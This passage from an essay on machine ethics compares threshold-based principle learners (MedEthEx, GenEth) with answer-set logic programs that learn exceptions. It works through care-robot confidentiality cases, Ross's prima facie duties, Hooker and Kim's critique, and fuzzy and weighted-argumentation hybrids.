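The last principle fits the three cases but is too permissive. If two actions have equal scores, it prefers each of them to the other. The earlier GenEth paper deals with this by treating ties as further negative examples. Raising the bounds a little more gives

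**C ≥ 1 and H ≥ −1, or H ≥ 2.**

This accepts (+2, 0) and (+2, −1) through the condition on both duties, and (−2, +3) through "H ≥ 2". It rejects their mirror images (−2, 0), (+2, −3) and (−2, +1). It also never prefers each of two actions to the other.

Cases 4 and 5 can't go into the training data, because the matter isn't private and neither action is preferable. They can still be used to check the stricter principle, which correctly gives no preference for their differentials of (0, 0). ILASP needed both cases to avoid prohibiting harmless remarks. A threshold learner doesn't make that mistake, because whoever assigns the scores has already decided that nothing confidential is involved.

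### A sixth case

In case 6, the resident has told the robot that a visiting child swallowed some of her tablets. An ambulance is already on its way, as in case 3, but the judge considers disclosure right. If the scores are also the same as in case 3, disclosing has differentials of (−2, +1), the mirror-image pair that the learner must reject in case 3. Lower bounds cannot fit both cases, because they would have to accept and reject the same pair of numbers.

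GenEth would ask the ethicist what distinguishes the cases. If the answer is that harm to a child is more serious, disclosure can have an H score of +2 instead of +1. Its differential rises to 2, which the existing principle accepts without any change. If the answer is that children have a special claim to protection, the ethicist can add a duty, K. Disclosure then has a K differential of +2 in case 6, and the principle becomes

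C ≥ 1 and H ≥ −1 and K ≥ −1, or H ≥ 2, or K ≥ 1.

The new duty appears twice. "K ≥ 1" makes disclosure preferable, and "K ≥ −1" stops the old alternative from also preferring silence.

The logic program needs one extra condition:

```
wrong(X) :- private(X), not ex(X).
ex(X)    :- danger(X), not ex2(X).
ex2(X)   :- help_coming(X), not child(X).
```

The ambulance cancels the exception for danger, except when a child is at risk. Adding this exception doesn't require anyone to rescore old cases or decide how strongly each action serves a new duty. The advantage is limited, though, because somebody must still declare and record `child`, as with `danger`, before ILASP can use it. Until then, ILASP can't resolve the case any more than GenEth can, though GenEth at least prompts a person for what is missing.

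### Why a rise in every duty cannot reverse a verdict

The commonsense inference behind MedEthEx follows from the form of the rules, whatever cases the learner receives. Suppose action *a* is preferable to action *b* under a principle, with differentials *d*. Then *d* satisfies at least one of the principle's alternatives, which means that *d*ᵢ ≥ *v*ᵢ for every duty *i*. If the differentials change to *d*′ and none decreases, then *d*′ᵢ ≥ *d*ᵢ ≥ *v*ᵢ, so *d*′ satisfies the same alternative and *a* is still preferable.

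Action *b* can't become preferred to *a* either. The differentials in favour of *b* are −*d* before the change and −*d*′ after it, and no entry of −*d*′ is higher than the matching entry of −*d*. If the principle accepted −*d*′, it would also have accepted −*d*, and so would have preferred *b* to *a* before the change. A principle that never prefers each of two actions to the other therefore can't switch from preferring *a* to preferring *b* when every differential in favour of *a* rises.

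It also follows that thresholds can fit a set of cases if and only if no negative example is at least as high on every duty as some positive example. If a negative example is that high, any threshold principle that accepts the positive example also accepts the negative one. Otherwise, a learner can give each positive case its own alternative, using the case's differentials as the bounds. Cases 1 to 3 meet this condition, but adding case 6 violates it.

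Rules with exceptions have no such limit. In the care robot's program, danger, an ambulance and a child at risk each reverse the verdict in turn. The threshold system reaches the same verdicts in cases 1 to 3 only because a person has already lowered the score for harm prevention to account for the ambulance. The person who assigns the scores still has to apply the exceptions, and the learned principle contains no record of how.

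### Degrees and trade-offs

Thresholds do better when cases differ in degree. Suppose three residents confide in the robot, and disclosing would cost each of them the same amount of privacy:

| What the resident is hiding | Differentials for disclosing | Threshold principle |
|---|---|---|
| a mild cold | −2, +1 | refuse |
| that she has stopped taking her heart medication | −2, +2 | disclose |
| a plan to poison the soup | −2, +4 | disclose |

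None of these cases occurs in the training data. The principle handles them because a harm of 4 meets any minimum that a harm of 3 meets. The logic program has only `danger`. If the developer recorded separate facts for mild, serious and extreme danger, a learner could treat them as a scale only if the background knowledge included their order.

But the principle is only as detailed as the cases it was learned from. It treats every breach of confidence alike, from a resident's shoe size to her medical history. More cases could add alternatives such as "C ≥ 3 and H ≥ −2", which would let a very private matter outweigh a larger harm. With enough alternatives, a threshold principle can represent any trade-off in which more of each duty is better.

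A bound can also end up lower than anyone intended. One new question in the Ethical Turing Test involved a driver mildly exceeding the speed limit, whereas GenEth had learned from a case where the driver greatly exceeded it. If mild speeding scores 1 where gross speeding scored 2, the car would gain 2 points on keeping to the limit and lose 2 on autonomy by taking over. The printed principle requires only a gain of at least 1 and no great loss in harm prevention, so the car would take over.

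Comparing two actions at a time can also produce a cycle. Suppose the robot can stay silent (C +1, H −1), drop a hint (0, 0) or disclose everything (−1, +1). Silence beats the hint, with differentials of (+1, −1), and the hint beats full disclosure by the same amounts. But full disclosure beats silence, because its H differential is 2. Anderson and Anderson say that a principle can define a transitive relation, in which if one action beats a second and the second beats a third, the first also beats the third. They propose using this relation to sort a list of actions, but lower bounds alone don't guarantee transitivity. The logic program avoids cycles because it evaluates each action separately, but for the same reason it can't rank two acceptable actions.

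### The same four cases in a logic program

ASP can express thresholds directly. With the differentials as facts, the confidentiality principle takes two rules:

```
prefer(A,B) :- diff(A,B,c,C), diff(A,B,h,H), C >= 1, H >= -1.
prefer(A,B) :- diff(A,B,h,H), H >= 2.
```

A programmer could add `not ex(A,B)` to either rule, so threshold rules are a small part of what ASP can express. The methods differ in which rules each learner is allowed to produce. GenEth can raise a lower bound or add an alternative, but its rules cannot contain an upper bound or a `not`. This restriction prevents it from learning some rules, including some very bad ones.

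The MedEthEx cases show this. Suppose ILASP receives the same four verdicts, with the facts `harm`, `severe_harm`, `benefit`, `large_benefit` and `fully_autonomous`, and has to learn when to accept a refusal. Worked by hand, there are two shortest programs, each with five literals. One is

```
accept :- fully_autonomous.
accept :- not harm, not large_benefit.
```

This agrees with the MedEthEx principle in all 18 possible cases, and it is easier to read than the four lines of bounds. The other program replaces the first rule:

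```
accept :- severe_harm.
accept :- not harm, not large_benefit.
```

In the second program, the health worker accepts any refusal that will severely harm the patient. Both programs fit the four verdicts, because the man who refused the antibiotic was the only patient whose decision was fully autonomous and the only one facing severe harm. ILASP could return either program, though the second disagrees with MedEthEx in seven of the 18 cases. MedEthEx can't learn the second program, because it uses lower bounds, under which a greater harm is never a reason for an action. With so few cases, this built-in assumption is more useful than the freedom to write exceptions. One more verdict, on a patient who faces severe harm but isn't fully autonomous, would rule out the second program.

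This is a calculation on four cases, not an experiment. Neither the Andersons, in their papers on MedEthEx and GenEth, nor Dyoub and colleagues, in their chatbot and care robot papers, test a threshold learner and an exception learner on the same data. The closest comparison is in the 2014 GenEth paper, where Anderson and Anderson report, without giving numbers, that a decision tree built from the six driving cases covered fewer new cases than GenEth's principle and was harder to read.

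### Outweighed duties and cancelled duties

The two methods also reflect different ideas about what happens to a duty when another consideration overrides it. Ross held that people have several prima facie duties, such as keeping promises, making amends and not causing harm, which they should try to satisfy but which a stronger duty can override. He left people to judge for themselves which duty is stronger in a particular case, and Anderson and colleagues developed MedEthEx to supply a procedure for deciding this.

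For Ross, an overridden duty keeps its force. Someone who breaks a promise to help at an accident did the right thing but still owes the other person an explanation. Duty differentials preserve this. In case 2, disclosure wins with (−2, +3), and the −2 remains in the record. An exception removes the duty instead. Once the program derives `ex(c2)`, it no longer derives that there is anything wrong with disclosure. (Weak constraints are a way to keep the cost in ASP.)

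This matters when there are several ways to break a confidence. The robot could tell a nurse about the overdose in private or announce it in the dining room. If both bring help equally fast, telling the nurse has differentials of (+1, 0) over the announcement, so it is preferable under the threshold principle. Under the logic program, neither disclosure is wrong. A developer could restrict the exception to disclosures that reveal no more than necessary, but would have to anticipate the need for that restriction.

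Other exceptions cancel a duty. If the resident has agreed to the disclosure, the robot doesn't break a confidence and owes nobody an apology. The rule `ex(X) :- consent(X)` describes this well. In a threshold system, the person assigning the scores would have to give disclosure a 0 for confidentiality instead of −1. A program that uses the same predicate `ex` for both danger and consent doesn't record that danger outweighs the duty of confidentiality while consent cancels it.

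Particularists, who doubt that a list of exceptions ever ends, object to both methods. They also deny that a feature always counts in the same direction. Pleasure is usually a reason in favour of an action, but a bully's pleasure in tormenting somebody makes the action worse. A lower bound on pleasure can't express this, since more pleasure can only help an action pass. A rule in a logic program can at least include the condition `not cruel(X)`.

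The Andersons could answer that a bully's pleasure doesn't satisfy any duty and so should score 0. They could answer almost any counterexample this way, because if a score measures how well an action satisfies a duty, rather than how much pleasure or harm there is, a higher score is better nearly by definition. But assigning the scores then requires moral judgments as difficult as the ones the principle was supposed to settle, much as applying the chatbot's predicate "exploits emotions" did.

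### Hooker and Kim's criticism

In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (2018), Hooker and Kim criticise the Andersons for relying on ethicists' intuitions. They argue that intuitions can change with morally irrelevant details, and that those of professionals are not much better than anyone else's. A major reason for building autonomous machines is to avoid human error, so it would be odd to train them on fallible human reactions. The method also gives no answer when ethicists disagree, although a machine may have to act anyway, because doing nothing is also a choice.

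Hooker and Kim's evidence about professionals is indirect because, as they acknowledge in a note, the review they cite compares ethicists' beliefs with their behaviour and doesn't test their intuitions. Their point about disagreement is stronger. The even splits in the Ethical Turing Test suggest that disagreement isn't rare, and the care robot has to decide what to do about an overdose even when ethicists disagree.

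Hooker and Kim also object that the weight given to a violation of autonomy would depend on how many people profit from it, which it should not. Suppose a company could please the media and raise its share price by falsely testifying against a manager, who would go to prison. If 10,000 shareholders each gain one point of benefit, the violation of the manager's autonomy must score −10,001 to rule out the false testimony, but with one shareholder −2 would be enough.

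This would be a serious problem for a system that added up scores, which MedEthEx and GenEth don't do. Every line of the MedEthEx principle requires an autonomy differential of at least −2, so an action with a differential of −3 fails however large the benefit. The objection has some force against smaller violations. At −2, the fourth line allows the action once the benefit reaches 3, and Anderson and colleagues let the number of people affected contribute to a score, so ten thousand shareholders might be enough. Whether the number of people who benefit can override autonomy depends on the cases from which the system learned.

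Hooker and Kim propose to derive rules from the logic of acting for reasons. An action plan has the form "if these reasons apply, do this", and it must pass three tests:

- **Generalisation:** the agent can rationally believe that the reasons would still hold if everyone who had them acted in the same way.
- **Autonomy:** the plan doesn't interfere with other people's ethical action plans, unless they have given informed consent.
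- **Utility:** among the actions that pass the other tests, the agent can rationally believe that this one does the most good.

Hooker and Kim apply their tests to the patient who declines a reminder when the medication would bring only a small benefit. The Andersons' ethicists say the machine shouldn't notify the overseer, out of respect for autonomy. Hooker and Kim reply that notifying doesn't prevent the patient from doing anything. It could violate autonomy if it led to a loss of privileges, unless the patient had agreed to such a rule beforehand. Since they assume notifying does more good, their tests support notifying.

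The generalisation test gives a reason for the verdict in case 1, which the two learning methods take as given. If care robots disclosed private matters whenever someone asked, residents would stop confiding in them, and there would be nothing left to disclose. But the result depends on how one describes the plan. In one of Hooker and Kim's examples, an ambulance driver uses the siren because he is late for a meeting with his boss. The narrow plan passes because few drivers are ever in exactly that situation, but the broader plan of using the siren whenever it is important to be on time fails. Hooker and Kim require the most general plan that truly describes the driver's reasons. A person still has to decide which plan that is, so their claim that the method needs human judgment only in matters of fact seems optimistic.

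Hooker and Kim consider one reply that the Andersons had already given, that machines shouldn't decide cases on which ethicists disagree. The journal version of *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, November 2018) still bases the principles on a consensus of ethicists, which the Andersons expect to emerge in many of the areas where people are likely to use autonomous systems. Where it does, they have a reasonable defence, since a machine that follows the consensus would at least behave as most experts would advise. This doesn't answer the charge that the experts could all be wrong.

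### Rules that combine exceptions with degrees

A threshold can decide whether an exception's condition holds. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* uses one for the robot that keeps the curtains closed while the user is undressed, unless the user is highly distressed. The paper turns the "unless" clauses into a chain of if-then-else conditions and treats distress as a matter of degree. The robot rates the user's age, blood pressure, heart rate and temperature, and rules such as "if all of these are high, distress is high" turn the ratings into a score. Low distress counts as 0.2, medium as 0.5 and high as 0.8, and the score is an average of these values, weighted by how well the readings match each rule.

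In the paper's case study, the user's distress score is 0.635, above the cut-off of 0.6, so the robot opens the curtains even though she is undressed. The paper classifies 0.635 as high distress, based on a diagram of overlapping areas. But under its formula, if only the rules for medium and high distress applied, medium would have 55% of the weight and high 45%. A cut-off of 0.65, halfway between the two levels, would have kept the curtains closed. Fuzzy logic makes the condition more precise, but somebody still has to choose the cut-off, which determines whether the robot protects the user's privacy or does what she asks.

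*Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that assigns weights to the facts of a situation but not to the ethical principles. The system runs in ASP, and two of its developers, Dyoub and Lisi, also worked on the chatbot that learned from a trainer. Each principle is an assumption that an argument can defeat. In their example, a patient with a severe illness and reduced mental capacity refuses medication. The risk of harm has a weight of 7 and the refusal a weight of 9. Beneficence supports giving the medication, which provides an argument against autonomy. Autonomy supports withholding it, which provides an argument against beneficence.

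The program finds one answer set that keeps beneficence and another that keeps autonomy. If the user tolerates an inconsistency of 7, a third keeps both principles by ignoring the arguments against them, so it recommends both giving and withholding the medication. Baldi and colleagues choose between the actions by comparing their support, which is 9 for withholding and 7 for giving. They therefore weakly recommend withholding, and a human operator can overrule this.

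Like Ross, they leave the losing principle in view, since the operator sees what each option would violate. But the principles aren't as free of weights as they seem. Comparing 7 with 9 assumes that a point of risk matters exactly as much as a point of reluctance. The patient's reduced mental capacity also raises the risk without making the refusal count for less. MedEthEx treats a similar fact differently, because a refusal that isn't fully autonomous is easier to challenge. (Baldi and colleagues describe MedEthEx as computing a weighted sum of duties, which conflicts with the Andersons' own account and with the proof that no weights fit its training cases.)

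People wrote the rules of both hybrids by hand. A learner could in principle produce something similar, since ILASP has already learned a condition with a number in it, the traveller's rule about crime ratings above 3. For the care robot, a program could use the harm prevention differential for disclosure as a fact and keep the exceptions as rules:

```
wrong(X) :- private(X), not ex(X).
ex(X)    :- harm_prevention(X,H), H >= 2.
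ex(X)    :- harm_prevention(X,H), H >= 1, child(X).
```

This gives the right verdict in all six cases. It distinguishes a cold from an overdose without needing a new duty or a new score for the child. It no longer mentions the ambulance, because the person who assigns the scores has already accounted for it.
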